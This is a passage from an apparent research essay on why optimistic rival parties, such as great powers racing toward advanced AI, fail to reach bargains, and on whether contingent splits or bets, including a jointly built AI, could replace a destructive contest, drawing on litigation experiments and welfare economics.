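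Even a weak preference for one side may be enough to affect a person's forecast. *Hope, Optimism, and Expectations for the Political Future*, a study of British voters, asked respondents which of the two main parties they would rather see win the next election, even if they identified with neither. It notes that earlier research found that merely preferring a side affects expectations, but that wishful thinking is likely to be strongest among the strongest partisans. People who would negotiate for a movement or a state are usually committed to it, so surveys of ordinary voters may understate how optimistic these negotiators would be.

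### Objective values and slow-moving policies

Moral realists who expect the truth to prevail have a reason to be optimistic about their values, and one experiment suggests that people reason this way. Rogers and colleagues asked 277 people whether they preferred Apple or Android phones. Some then wrote two or three sentences on why a sensible person might share their preference, while the others wrote about why a sensible person might prefer the other system. The first group rated their choice as more objective (50 out of 100, compared with 40 in the second group). They were also more likely to expect their system to be more popular in five years (85% compared with 70%).

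The paper concludes that people are more confident that others will come to share their views when they regard those views as objective. But the second group had also just thought of reasons for the opposite choice, which could have lowered their confidence directly. Choosing a phone is also very different from judging a moral question, so the result only modestly supports the idea that moral realists will be more optimistic bargainers.

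Expecting to persuade people is also different from expecting to prevail. In a study of 208 Americans, 96% of those who thought opinion on marijuana or same-sex marriage would move their way expected the law to do the same. For government surveillance and military spending, only 57% did. Most participants thought public opinion affected policy on the first two issues, but far fewer thought so for the other two. A race for a decisive strategic advantage seems closer to military spending than to marriage law, so a movement could be confident of persuading people and still doubt that it will gain control.

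### The same question in four countries

Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 824 people in China, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They asked each person whether they were on the left, on the right or in the middle, and which of these most people in their country would be in 20 years. In Japan, 73% predicted that most would share their own position, as did 68% in China, 60% in the United Kingdom and 45% in the Netherlands. The researchers compared these figures with the 33% expected by chance.

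That is weak evidence of bias, because if most people in a country are centrists and will remain so, a centrist who predicts this is correct. A better sign of bias is that people on the left, on the right and in the middle were each more likely than the others to predict that the future would favor their own group. This was true in all four countries, although in the Netherlands the overall relationship between people's politics and their forecasts was too weak to distinguish from chance.

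The results suggest that Americans are not alone in being optimistic about their own views. But they do not show how Chinese people rate their country's chances against the United States, because the question was about political opinion within each country. A Chinese reformist and a Chinese conservative could disagree about what Chinese politics will look like in 2035 while expecting the same country to lead in AI.

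### Does confidence make people complacent?

A side that expects to win may do less to win. In June 2014, the Democratic Governors Association, which raises money for Democratic candidates, sent fundraising emails about the Florida governor's race to 660,542 addresses. Working with Rogers and colleagues, it told a random half of the recipients that a new poll had the Democrats ahead by 44 to 40, and the rest that a new poll had the Democrats behind by 42 to 41. Both polls were real.

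Of the people who read that their side was ahead, 145 gave a total of $2,954.50, while 196 of those who read that it was behind gave $4,413. The statistical evidence is strong for the difference in the number of donors and weaker for the difference in money. But the emails described an election a few months away, and a deficit also gives people a more urgent reason to donate. The results are therefore indirect evidence about someone who expects to win a contest decades from now.

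If the result does carry over, it makes bargaining harder, because a movement that expects to prevail will demand a large share to settle. If the movement also neglects recruiting and fundraising, its real chances will fall, and its rival may notice this first.

### Two sides with the same evidence

Outside the laboratory, as in Watanabe's malpractice cases, it is hard to tell whether optimism or private information prevented an agreement. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the economists Linda Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer gave both sides the same case file, so neither had private information about the case.

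*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor 2006) describes the procedure, in which two people negotiate over a real Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Each participant reads 27 pages of testimony and knows that the other has the same pages. A Texas judge who read the same material awarded the motorcyclist $30,560, but the participants do not know the amount. Before they negotiate, each predicts the award, earning a dollar if the prediction is within $5,000, and says what settlement a neutral person would consider fair.

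They then have 30 minutes to agree. Every five minutes, both submit a bid. If the bids overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. Otherwise, each side pays $5,000 in legal fees. If a pair never settles, the judge's award applies and each side pays $25,000 in fees. The participants play for small amounts of real money, with $10,000 in the lawsuit worth $1 to them.

The experimenters varied when people learned which side they were on. Some learned this before reading the file. Others read the file, predicted the award and judged what was fair, and learned their side only just before the negotiation. Everyone knew their side by the time they bargained and had the same reasons to bluff. Yet pairs who had known their sides from the beginning were less likely to settle. Autor notes that the order no longer seems to matter after controlling for differences in what the two sides believed.

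Earlier experiments in the series had found that pairs who disagreed more about the award were less likely to settle, but this might have been because stubborn people both overrate their case and refuse to compromise. Randomizing the order rules that out as the whole explanation, since there is no reason to expect more stubborn people in one group.

The disagreement is also hard to defend as a difference in priors. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that plaintiffs in this series predicted awards almost twice as large, on average, as defendants did. Both sides had the same evidence, knew this, and were assigned their roles at random. A plaintiff who accepts this cannot think that his role gave him a better view of the case, just as Hanson's optimistic sister knows that she got the gene only by luck.

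### Who gets to read the file first?

The people who learned their side late are the closest laboratory counterpart to parties who bargain before they know their position. They knew their side by the time they bargained, but forming their opinion of the evidence before they had an interest in it was enough to make agreement more likely.

The United States and China cannot read the evidence before learning which side they are on. Each may be uncertain whether it will win, but it has always known which country it is, and its analysts read every report with that knowledge. Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists also already know their side. All of them resemble the people who learned their side first and found it harder to agree.

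The two powers might be able to imitate this in part by asking outside experts to estimate the odds from a description that did not identify the countries, and agreeing beforehand to take the answer seriously. But it would be hard to hide the countries' identities from anyone who knew enough to judge the odds, and each government would still know which side it was on when it read the answer.

### A smaller effect in a replication

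Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when people knew their role before studying the case, but the difference was substantially smaller. In a Bayesian analysis comparing the original effect with no effect, the new data shifted most of the credibility to no effect.

Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless call the replication successful. They attribute the Bayesian result to the smaller effect they found in a highly controlled setting. This verdict is generous. The replication supports the direction of the original finding, but the effect size reported in 1995 is a poor guide to how many deals this bias would destroy.

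Their data also suggest how the bias works. People who knew their role gave more weight to the legal arguments that favored them, and this accounted for the whole effect of role on settlement. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, similarly attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. But in the original procedure, people rated the arguments only after the negotiation. Someone who had just refused a settlement might rate the arguments for his side highly to justify the refusal, so these ratings are weak evidence of what caused it.

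### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

If optimism causes failures to settle, reducing it should prevent some of them. Babcock and colleagues tested this with 98 business students from Chicago and Pennsylvania, using the same lawsuit and rewarding them with points toward a course grade. All the students knew their side before they read the file. Half then read a warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are surprised by the judge's ruling. These students also had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

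| | Listed weaknesses | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 23 | 26 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 4% | 35% |
| Average amount by which the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's | $4,676 | $21,783 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $13,478 | $27,308 |
| Average number of rounds, with failure counted as seven | 2.4 | 4.1 |

The students who listed weaknesses settled faster on average, mainly because almost all of them settled. Without the pairs that failed to settle, the average falls to about 2.2 rounds for those who made the list and 2.5 for those who did not.

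The list seems to have had more effect than the warning. In earlier research, Babcock and colleagues only told disputants about the bias, which changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. The disputants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Aumann's theorem requires nearly the opposite. If Red's leaders hear that rivals usually overrate their own chances, they may dismiss Blue's confidence as bias and keep their own.

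The result is striking, but the sample was small. Only ten of the 49 pairs failed to settle, nine of them in the group without a list. Autor also notes that the students may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see, and lists low stakes and inexperienced participants as other possible weaknesses.

### Was there really nothing to agree on?

Adding up the shares of the $100,000 that the two sides expected to end up with puts the gaps in the students' predictions in the same terms as the earlier thresholds for mutual optimism. If a plaintiff expects the judge to award $60,000 and the defendant expects to pay only $40,000, each expects to end up with 60%, for a total of 120%. The total averaged about 122% for pairs without a list and about 105% for pairs with one.

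For the ten pairs that failed to settle, the average gap was $41,800, meaning the two sides' expected shares added up to about 142%. Settling in the first round would save a pair $50,000 in combined fees, so two linear parties could agree on some payment as long as their expected shares added up to no more than 150%. At the start, therefore, the typical failed pair had settlements available that both sides should have preferred to a trial.

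Those settlements disappeared quickly. After one failed round, only $40,000 of the fees could still be saved, which is slightly less than the average gap. From then on, a pair with the average gap could not find an offer that both sides preferred to a trial. A pair with a gap of $21,783 would have reached the same point after three failed rounds.

Optimism alone therefore does not explain why the typical failed pair did not settle at once. Each side knew the facts of the case but not the other side's prediction, and each could hope to move the midpoint in its favor with a tough bid. The same temptation to ask for too much leads Red to make a low offer in Slantchev and Tarar's model. Optimism made this temptation more dangerous because it left the students only a few minutes in which a tough bid would do no lasting harm.

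### Wanting more than one expects

People may also refuse a settlement because they think they deserve more, whatever they expect from a trial. Babcock and colleagues describe a study by Messick and Sentis (1979), in which one person worked seven hours for $25 and another worked ten. People thought $35.24 was fair pay for the ten hours if they imagined having worked them, but $30.29 if the other person had. They didn't have to predict anything, so the difference concerns only fairness.

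*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found a similar tendency in negotiations where failing to settle led to a strike that cost both sides money. In the motorcycle accident experiments, people's ideas of a fair settlement may have shifted with their predictions, which makes the two hard to separate. Because the order was random in the 1995 experiment, it shows that knowing one's side early can cause a failure to settle, but not how much of this comes from expecting to win and how much from feeling entitled to win.

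A movement that gives itself a 20% chance of prevailing might still turn down 30% of the future's resources because it regards its rival's plans for the rest as an outrage. Rival value systems might therefore fail to reach a deal even if they agree on the odds.

### Lawyers and unions

Students who have spent half an hour on a case may not behave like professionals. Spamann (2024) cites evidence that practicing lawyers' forecasts for their own cases also favor their own side. But lawyers can choose which side to represent, and a lawyer who finds the plaintiff's case convincing is more likely to represent the plaintiff. So opposing lawyers' forecasts could differ even if taking a side did not change anyone's mind.

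To avoid the problem, researchers assign the sides themselves. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 students from 12 American law schools to represent the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case. They note that in previous research, lawyers and law students in such roles were on average overconfident and had self-serving ideas of what was fair. However, a simulated client is less demanding than a real one.

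Babcock and Loewenstein review a field study of bargaining between two organized groups, teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Researchers asked both sides which other school districts were relevant for comparison. Failures to agree were more common where the answers were self-serving. Autor points out that the negotiators may have answered strategically and that a third factor could have influenced both their answers and the strikes. For example, a union that distrusts its board may both choose high-paying districts for comparison and be quicker to strike.

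Distrust of this kind matters less in the laboratory because the experimenter enforces every settlement, so a plaintiff who agrees to $40,000 will get it. Two powers dividing future resources would have no such assurance, and they could fail to agree even if listing their weaknesses had removed all their optimism.

### One contest, with no second trial

Nobody has observed parties bargaining over permanent control of most of the future's resources, and it is unclear whether such stakes would make them more realistic about their chances or less. A government has more reason than a student to look for weaknesses in its own position, and it can pay people to do so. But its leaders would also want to win far more than someone betting a few cents on Trump's popularity, which could make them less realistic.

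Experience is unlikely to correct this bias. Babcock and colleagues argue that disputants could discover their own bias only by going to trial repeatedly and getting less than they expected. Even then, many would blame the judges. A contest for the future would happen only once, and by the time the loser discovered its mistake, it would have nothing left to bargain with.

The experiments also don't show how the parties would value what they were dividing. Sums of a few dollars give people little reason to avoid risk, so the students' utility was probably close to linear. Suppose two powers with linear utility had the average optimism of the students who made no list, about 122%, and each would lose a tenth of the whole in a contest. They would narrowly fail to find a division that both could accept. Two powers with logarithmic utility could agree easily, even if they were as optimistic as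 the ten pairs that failed.

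## Can the parties bet on their disagreement instead of fighting over it?

When both parties expect to win, there may be no fixed split that gives both enough. A contingent split avoids this problem by making their shares depend on the outcome. For example, whichever of Red and Blue turns out to be stronger could take most of the resources. Since each expects to be the stronger one, each expects to get the larger share.

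Suppose for now that a later event, such as a series of public tests, will reveal which party would have won the contest, and that both will honor the result. (Finding such an event and collecting the stake is a separate problem.)

### Winner takes all without a contest

With linear values, the contest is worth *p* − *a* to Red and *q* − *b* to Blue, which is each party's estimate of its own chance of winning minus its losses from fighting. Suppose they instead agree that whichever party turns out to be stronger will take everything peacefully. This agreement is worth *p* to Red and *q* to Blue, so Red gains *a* and Blue gains *b* compared with fighting, however optimistic they both are.

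If each side puts its own chance of winning at 95% and would lose the equivalent of 10% of the whole by fighting, each needs a fixed share of at least 85%, so no fixed split comes close to satisfying both. The peaceful bet is worth 95% of the whole to each side, by its own estimate. This works because the contest is already a bet on who is stronger, and the agreement keeps the same terms without the damage.

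The bet also has the same result as a fight, since one party ends up with everything and the other with nothing. Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists would avoid the waste of a destructive race, but they would not share the future, because one movement would still impose its values on the whole reachable universe.

The parties could agree to leave the loser something. If each puts its own chance of winning at *p*, each has the same cost of fighting *a*, and the loser keeps a share *f*, the deal is worth *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f* to each. Both prefer it to the contest as long as *f* is less than *a*/(2*p* − 1). With costs of 10%, the loser's share can be as high as 25% if both estimates are 70%, and about 11% if they are 95%.

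But neither party would ask for this protection. Each thinks it is more likely to give up the loser's share than to receive it, so both would rather bet everything. If each puts its own chance of winning at 70%, a deal that leaves the loser a quarter is worth 60% of the total to each, while winner-takes-all is worth 70%. If two linear parties are optimistic about their chances, someone else would have to insist on the loser's share.

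### How much would risk-averse parties bet?

Parties with logarithmic values would not want to bet everything, because losing would be ruinous. A short calculation gives the best terms for their bet.

Let *x* be Red's share if Red turns out to be stronger. Red gives this outcome a probability of *p*, and Blue gives it 1 − *q*. If the parties have equal bargaining weight, an efficient deal maximizes the sum of their expected values, so *x* should maximize

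*p* log *x* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *x*)

At the maximum, moving a little more to Red would add as much to Red's expected value as it takes from Blue's. This requires *p*/*x* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *x*), and therefore

*x* = *p* / (*p* + 1 − *q*)

By the same reasoning, Red's share if Blue turns out to be stronger is (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *q*). In each outcome, the parties divide the resources in proportion to the probabilities they gave that outcome. Each gives up resources mainly in the outcome it considers unlikely.

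In Forethought's example with 10,000 units, suppose each power gives itself a 95% chance of being the stronger. Under a contingent split, whichever turns out to be stronger receives 9,500 units and the other receives 500. On the logarithmic scale, this is worth 0.95 × 3.98 + 0.05 × 2.70, or about 3.91, to each of them, compared with 3.80 for the contest and 3.70 for an equal fixed split. Both powers therefore prefer the contingent split to the contest, which no fixed split could achieve at these estimates.

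The table converts these values into guaranteed units, assuming the contest uses up nothing. An equal fixed split is worth 5,000 units to each power in every row.

| Each power's estimate of its own chance | Stronger power's share under the best bet | Weaker power's share | What the bet is worth to each | What the contest is worth to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 5,429 | 631 |
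| 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 7,225 | 3,981 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 500 | 8,199 | 6,310 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 100 | 9,455 | 9,120 |

When the powers' estimates are 70%, they hardly need to bet, since an equal fixed split already gives them most of the benefit. Betting becomes essential above about 92.5%, where fixed splits fail. At 95%, the powers' valuations of the bet add up to about 16,400 units, although only 10,000 exist. One power will be badly disappointed, but it will have 500 units instead of the single unit the contest would have left it.

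For these powers, the contest is far too large a bet, because the winner gets 10,000 times as much as the loser, while their disagreement justifies a ratio of only 19 to 1. Parties with square-root values would choose the square of that ratio, 361 to 1. The ratio parties would choose grows without limit as their values become closer to linear.

An efficient bet is acceptable to both parties only if its weights leave each better off than the contest would, and equal weights may not do this. Suppose Red gives itself a 95% chance and Blue gives itself 35%. With equal weights, Red would get about 59% of the resources if it turned out to be stronger and 12.5% if it did not. Red would refuse, because it values this deal at 3.74 and expects 3.80 from the contest. If Red had twice Blue's weight, it would get about 75% if stronger and 22% if not, which it values at 3.85. Blue would value its side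 of this second deal at 3.58, far more than the 1.40 it expects from the contest.

### Shifting control to the better predictor

Robert Wilson's *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968) gives a general version of this rule for syndicates, which are groups that take a risk together and share the result. If the arrangement is efficient and nothing limits what members can pay each other, then in each outcome the product of three numbers is the same for every member: their bargaining weight, the probability they gave that outcome, and the value to them of one more unit. With logarithmic values, the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to what the member already has, which leads to the proportional split above.

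*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) extends the idea to a machine that acts for two parties over a long period. One motivating case is two nations deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together or compete to build separate ones. They might tell the joint system to maximize a weighted sum of their values and bargain over the weights. John Harsanyi had shown that fixed weights are efficient when everyone has the same beliefs, but Critch proves that they can be inefficient when the parties' beliefs differ.

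In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the color. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split.

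No fixed pair of weights produces this policy. Whatever the cake's color, the robot gives all of it to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, gives all of it to Bob if her weight is below one third, and cuts it in half if her weight is in between. To carry out the bet, the robot must change the weights after it sees the color.

Under Critch's theorem, the robot should judge what each party would gain by using that party's own beliefs, and it should multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party had given to what the robot has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, which Alice had thought 90% likely and Bob 10%. Alice's share of the weight rises to 90%, so she gets the whole cake. If each had been only 60% sure of the color, her share would have risen to 60%, and the robot would have cut the cake in half. That is the right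 result because the bet would then have been worth only 18 to each of them.

These changes accumulate. Suppose a joint system starts with equal weights for Red and Blue, then observes five events, each of which Red had considered 80% likely and Blue 40% likely. Red's weight doubles relative to Blue's each time, so it ends up 32 times as large. If both parties have logarithmic values, the system should now devote about 97% of the resources to Red. Many small bets can therefore concentrate control almost as much as one large bet would.

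Critch derives the shift in control from efficiency alone, without assuming that good predictors deserve more control. Any policy without the shift leaves out a bet that both parties would have liked to make. The party that gains control has only predicted the system's observations better, and the same observations would have favored it if the two parties had swapped values and kept their beliefs. Its gain therefore doesn't show that its values are right, though Critch remarks that the process might feel, from the inside, like discovering the answer to a moral question.

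In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell restate the result and see uses for it in contracts, treaties and joint ventures. Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent of this kind in 2018.

The theorem leaves much of the negotiation unsolved. A policy that serves only Red is also efficient by its definition, and Critch lists several further problems, including each party's alternatives to a deal and its reasons to lie. Under the proportional rule, a party can gain by understating its confidence. Suppose both powers are 95% confident and Blue admits it. Red would do best to claim that it is only 65% confident. If Red turned out to be stronger, it would still get about 9,290 units, because Blue considers that outcome so unlikely that Blue asks for little in that case. If Blue turned out to be stronger, Red would get about 2,690 units instead of the 500 it would get by being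 honest.

In a negotiation over a fixed split, by contrast, Red would want to exaggerate its confidence. If both powers made the claims that served them best, each would claim about 81%, and the deal would be worth about 7,560 units to each. They would lose some of the benefit of the honest bet but still do better than in the contest.

### High-low agreements in lawsuits

Litigants already make limited bets of this kind. In 2004, a truck driver hit a stationary pickup and injured its driver, Delbert Sanders. Sanders demanded $1.3 million and the defendants offered $500,000. Before the verdict, the two sides agreed that Sanders would receive at least $300,000 and at most $1.5 million. The jury awarded $5.25 million, so he received $1.5 million.

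Prescott, Spier and Yoon (2014), in *Trial and Settlement*, explain these high-low agreements with a model of mutual optimism. The two sides disagree too much to settle for a fixed payment, but a trial without an agreement may expose them to more risk than they want. A high-low agreement lets each side bet on its own case while limiting what it can lose.

In the model, the best gap between the high and low payments equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' odds, divided by the sum of their coefficients of risk aversion. Suppose the plaintiff gives a high award an 80% chance and the defendant gives it 20%. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, a ratio of 16. If each is risk-averse enough to value an even chance of $100,000 at about $38,000, the best gap is about $139,000. If both were half as risk-averse, the gap would double. If they agreed on the odds, the gap would be zero and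 the agreement would become an ordinary settlement.

Prescott and colleagues then examined claims that a large American insurer closed between January 2004 and March 2009. Of more than 45,000 disputed claims, 935 involved discussion of a high-low agreement and 246 produced one. The average lower limit was about $44,000 and the average upper limit was about $161,000. The two sides later settled 147 of these 246 cases, and the other 99 went to trial or arbitration. Of those 99, the final payment fell between the limits in 68%, at the lower limit in 15%, and at the upper limit in another 15%.

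As the model predicts, risky cases with low legal costs were the most likely to lead to such agreements. The odds that the two sides would discuss or sign one, instead of simply going to trial, were between five and nine times as high as in predictable, expensive cases. However, Prescott and colleagues could not observe what the litigants believed or how much they disliked risk. The pattern is consistent with optimistic litigants betting on their cases, but it does not prove that this was their reason.

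Companies use a similar device in mergers. When First Union bid for BancFlorida in 1994, it offered a fixed number of its shares for each BancFlorida share, but would adjust that number if its share price moved too far. BancFlorida's shareholders would get between $28 and $30 worth of stock per share, depending on First Union's share price. Prescott and colleagues suggest that such terms let buyers and sellers bet on different forecasts without taking too much risk.

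These examples suggest that people will sign contingent splits, but they are weaker evidence that such splits can replace a contest. A high-low agreement takes effect at a trial, so both sides still pay their lawyers. Red and Blue want to avoid the contest itself, which is their equivalent of the trial.

The agreement may still reduce what they spend. Prescott and colleagues also describe two risk-neutral litigants who can improve their chances by spending more on the case. Each spends an amount proportional to the square of the gap between the possible payments. Halving the gap therefore cuts spending by three quarters, and since the two sides' efforts cancel out, neither becomes less likely to win. Because spending rises with the gap, a bet that gives everything to the stronger party leaves both with a strong incentive to build up their strength, so two linear parties might avoid a war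 and still spend heavily trying to win the bet.

Such parties might even want to raise the stakes. Prescott and colleagues point out that optimistic, risk-neutral litigants would want the payments as far apart as possible. If both were certain of winning, they would sign a contract that paid twice the high award if the plaintiff won and nothing otherwise. Laws against gambling might prevent this. According to the Civil Jury Project's *High Low Agreements*, most jurisdictions have restrictions or guidance on when courts will enforce even ordinary high-low agreements.

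### What an offer to bet reveals

So far, each party has kept its estimate after hearing that the other wants to bet. This makes sense if they have different priors and already know each other's views, but much less sense if their confidence comes from private information.

Suppose Red and Blue share a prior, and each has a 10% chance of having made a secret breakthrough. A party with a breakthrough is certain to beat a party without one, and otherwise the odds are even. If Red has a breakthrough, it gives itself a 95% chance of winning (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5). If Blue has one too, it also gives itself a 95% chance. With logarithmic values, both would seem to prefer the 9,500-to-500 bet to an equal fixed split.

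But a party without a breakthrough gives itself only a 45% chance. The bet is worth about 1,880 units to that party, much less than the 5,000 from an equal split, so it would refuse. If Blue sincerely accepts, Red can infer that Blue has a breakthrough too and that the odds are even. The bet is then worth only about 2,180 units to Red, so Red withdraws and asks for the equal split. Blue does the same if it learns that Red wanted to bet.

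Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, model two people who discuss whether a proposed bet is acceptable and learn from each other's answers. They prove that if the two share a prior, and the structure of what each might know is common knowledge, the discussion eventually reveals enough to make the bet unacceptable. Like the no-trade theorem, this result rules out bets meant only to exploit private information.

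The failed bet still helps the parties in this example. Before discussing it, each party with a breakthrough wanted at least 6,310 units. Once both know the odds are even, each would settle for 100, so they can easily agree on a fixed split. However, this depends on honest answers. A party without a breakthrough might pretend to accept the bet, hoping to scare its rival into offering better terms. This bluff would be risky if acceptance were binding.

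If the two estimates of 95% came from different priors, Red would learn nothing new from Blue's acceptance, and both would still want the bet. Critch's theorem assumes that the parties have reached this point. Critch and Russell expect the parties' beliefs to change during negotiations, and they apply the theorem to whatever disagreement remains once each knows what the other believes and sees no reason to change its mind. A system that shifted weight toward the better predictor before then might simply reward one party for having better spies.

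Contingent splits can still help with secrets that will come out later, but they do so by avoiding a contest rather than exploiting a disagreement. In the earlier example, the contest would take 10% from each side, and only Blue knew whether its chance of winning was 70% or 30%. No procedure could guarantee peace if Red thought Blue's chance was probably 30%.

Suppose a later inspection will reveal whether Blue is strong or weak. The parties could agree that Blue will get 70% if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. Red and both kinds of Blue prefer this to the contest, and Blue gains nothing by lying. Even if Red could make a single final offer, it would have no reason to gamble on Blue being weak. It could offer slightly more than 60% to a strong Blue and slightly more than 20% to a weak one, and either would accept. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (De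 Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) studies bargaining where private information becomes verifiable by the time the agreement takes effect, and identifies equilibria in which the parties always agree.

Real rivals probably have secrets as well as different priors, but once they understand each other, only the difference in priors gives them something to bet on. In *Almost Common Priors*, Hellman limits how much by defining a distance between the parties' priors, from 0 to 1. It cannot be common knowledge that every party expects to gain as much as this distance multiplied by the largest payment in the bet. If the distance is 0.05 and the largest payment is 1,000 units, for example, Red and Blue cannot have common knowledge that each expects to gain 50 units. The distance shrinks as the parties obtain more information, so a bet that attracts both sides today may offer them little after a few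 years of shared evidence.

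## Is a deal worth having if it rests on opposite predictions?

Rival powers could also bet on a moral question. In March 2026, a commenter called OscarD suggested such a deal under finm's forum post of Forethought's essay, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026). The United States and China would jointly build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They would agree on a process of moral reflection, train the AI on plenty of Western and Chinese texts, and let it act on its conclusions. OscarD presumes that each side sincerely thinks it is right, so the Americans would expect the AI to arrive at liberalism and the Chinese would expect socialism with Chinese characteristics.

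Disagreement makes this deal look better. Suppose two powers with linear values, Red and Blue, each think they have an 80% chance of winning a contest in which each would lose 10% of the whole whatever the outcome. Each would then accept a fixed split only if it got at least 70%, so no fixed split can satisfy both. But if each is also 95% sure that reflection would vindicate its own values, each values the joint AI at 95% of the whole, 25 percentage points more than the contest.

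OscarD counts this larger surplus as an advantage. However, the AI can hand over the whole only once, so the two powers' prospects under the joint AI add up to 100% of the whole whatever the true odds, compared with 80% under the contest. The powers think they gain 50 points between them, but only 20 of those come from avoiding the contest. The other 30 exist only because they expect opposite verdicts.

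### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that people may share a preference for conflicting reasons. He calls this spurious unanimity and thinks it carries no moral weight.

His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbor. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and techniques to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. Everyone is in favor, but an international organization that built the bridge for that reason would certainly disappoint one group.

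The joint AI has the same structure if the alternative is an equal split, worth 50 to each power. The AI will endorse either Red's values or Blue's, which is worth 100 to the power whose values it endorses and 0 to the other. Each power expects 95 from the AI, so both prefer it to the split. But if the true chance that it endorses Red's values is *r*, the AI's expected worth is 100*r* to Red and 100(1 − *r*) to Blue, so whatever one power gains over 50, the other loses.

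Mongin's argument does not assume that anyone is irrational, and it does not show that the deal is bad. He thinks an observer who has only the parties' conflicting reasons has no basis for judging the deal good or bad.

Choosing the contest can also be spurious. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* illustrates the idea with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Red and Blue each value the contest at 70 and an equal split at 50, so both would rather fight, even though fighting leaves a total of 80 between them instead of 100.

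### One belief under which everyone gains

Ruling out every deal between people who disagree would also rule out many useful ones. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, therefore propose a test with two conditions for replacing an arrangement *g* with another, *f*. Everyone affected must prefer *f* according to their own beliefs. There must also be a single belief *p*₀, which nobody need actually hold, under which they would all still prefer it:

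Σ *p*₀(*s*) *u*ᵢ(*f*(*s*)) > Σ *p*₀(*s*) *u*ᵢ(*g*(*s*)) for every affected party *i*

Here *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, and *u*ᵢ is the value that party *i* places on the result.

In one example, Ann and Bill each stake a dollar, Ann betting that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year and Bill that it won't. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds and Bill thinks it is one third, so both expect to gain. But the bet favors Ann only if the chance is above one half, and Bill only if it is below. The bet therefore fails a test that requires both to expect a gain under the same belief.

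In another example, Agnes wants an investor, Barry, to risk $1 million on her start-up in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success, and he thinks it has a 30% chance. Their deal passes because it does not depend on this disagreement. Both would expect to gain if they agreed on any probability of success above one in six.

A mediator can check the second condition without knowing what either party believes, which is useful when both have reasons to misstate their confidence. For Red and Blue, the mediator could assume even odds on every outcome. The joint AI would then be worth 50 to each power and the contest 40, so replacing the contest with the AI meets the condition. Replacing an equal split with the AI does not meet it, and neither does any other pure bet.

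### Every belief between the two

In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) consider a planner who knows that some of the parties' beliefs are distorted but not whose. The planner treats every weighted average of the parties' beliefs as reasonable. One option is better than another if the expected total of the parties' values is at least as high under all of these beliefs and higher under at least one.

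Their example is a bet between two economists, Joe and Bob, about what is inside a pillow. Joe is 90% sure it contains natural down, and Bob thinks the chance is only 10%. The loser pays the winner $100, but they have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner must spend $50 on a new one. Each expects to gain $35. But under any belief, the $100 payment cancels out and the two lose $50 between them, so not betting is better.

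A second version of the test avoids adding up different people's values. An arrangement is inefficient if, under each reasonable belief, some alternative would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may differ between beliefs. If Joe's belief is right, for example, both would do better if Bob gave Joe $80 and they kept the pillow.

Joe and Bob both want to bet, so the no-betting test cannot rank betting below not betting. Brunnermeier and colleagues can rank it lower because they ignore what each man expects under his own, possibly distorted, belief.

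The table applies both tests to Red and Blue, using the version of the belief-neutral test that adds up their values with equal weight. It includes a bet in which whichever power turns out to be stronger takes everything peacefully.

| Change | Value to each power, by its own estimate | Combined value under any shared belief | No-betting test | Belief-neutral test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split to bet on strength | 50 to 80 | 100 to 100 | Fails | No difference |
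| Contest to bet on strength | 70 to 80 | 80 to 100 | Passes | Better |
| Equal split to joint AI | 50 to 95 | 100 to 100 | Fails | No difference |
| Contest to joint AI | 70 to 95 | 80 to 100 | Passes | Better |
| Equal split to contest | 50 to 70 | 100 to 80 | Fails | Worse |

With diminishing returns, the bet produces less total value than an equal split. If the two logarithmic powers each give themselves a 95% chance of being stronger and agree to divide 10,000 units into 9,500 and 500, their values add up to about 6.7 whoever wins, compared with 7.4 for an equal split and 4 for the contest. But each power would rather fight than accept an equal split, and nobody can impose one on great powers, so the bet may be the best arrangement that both will sign.

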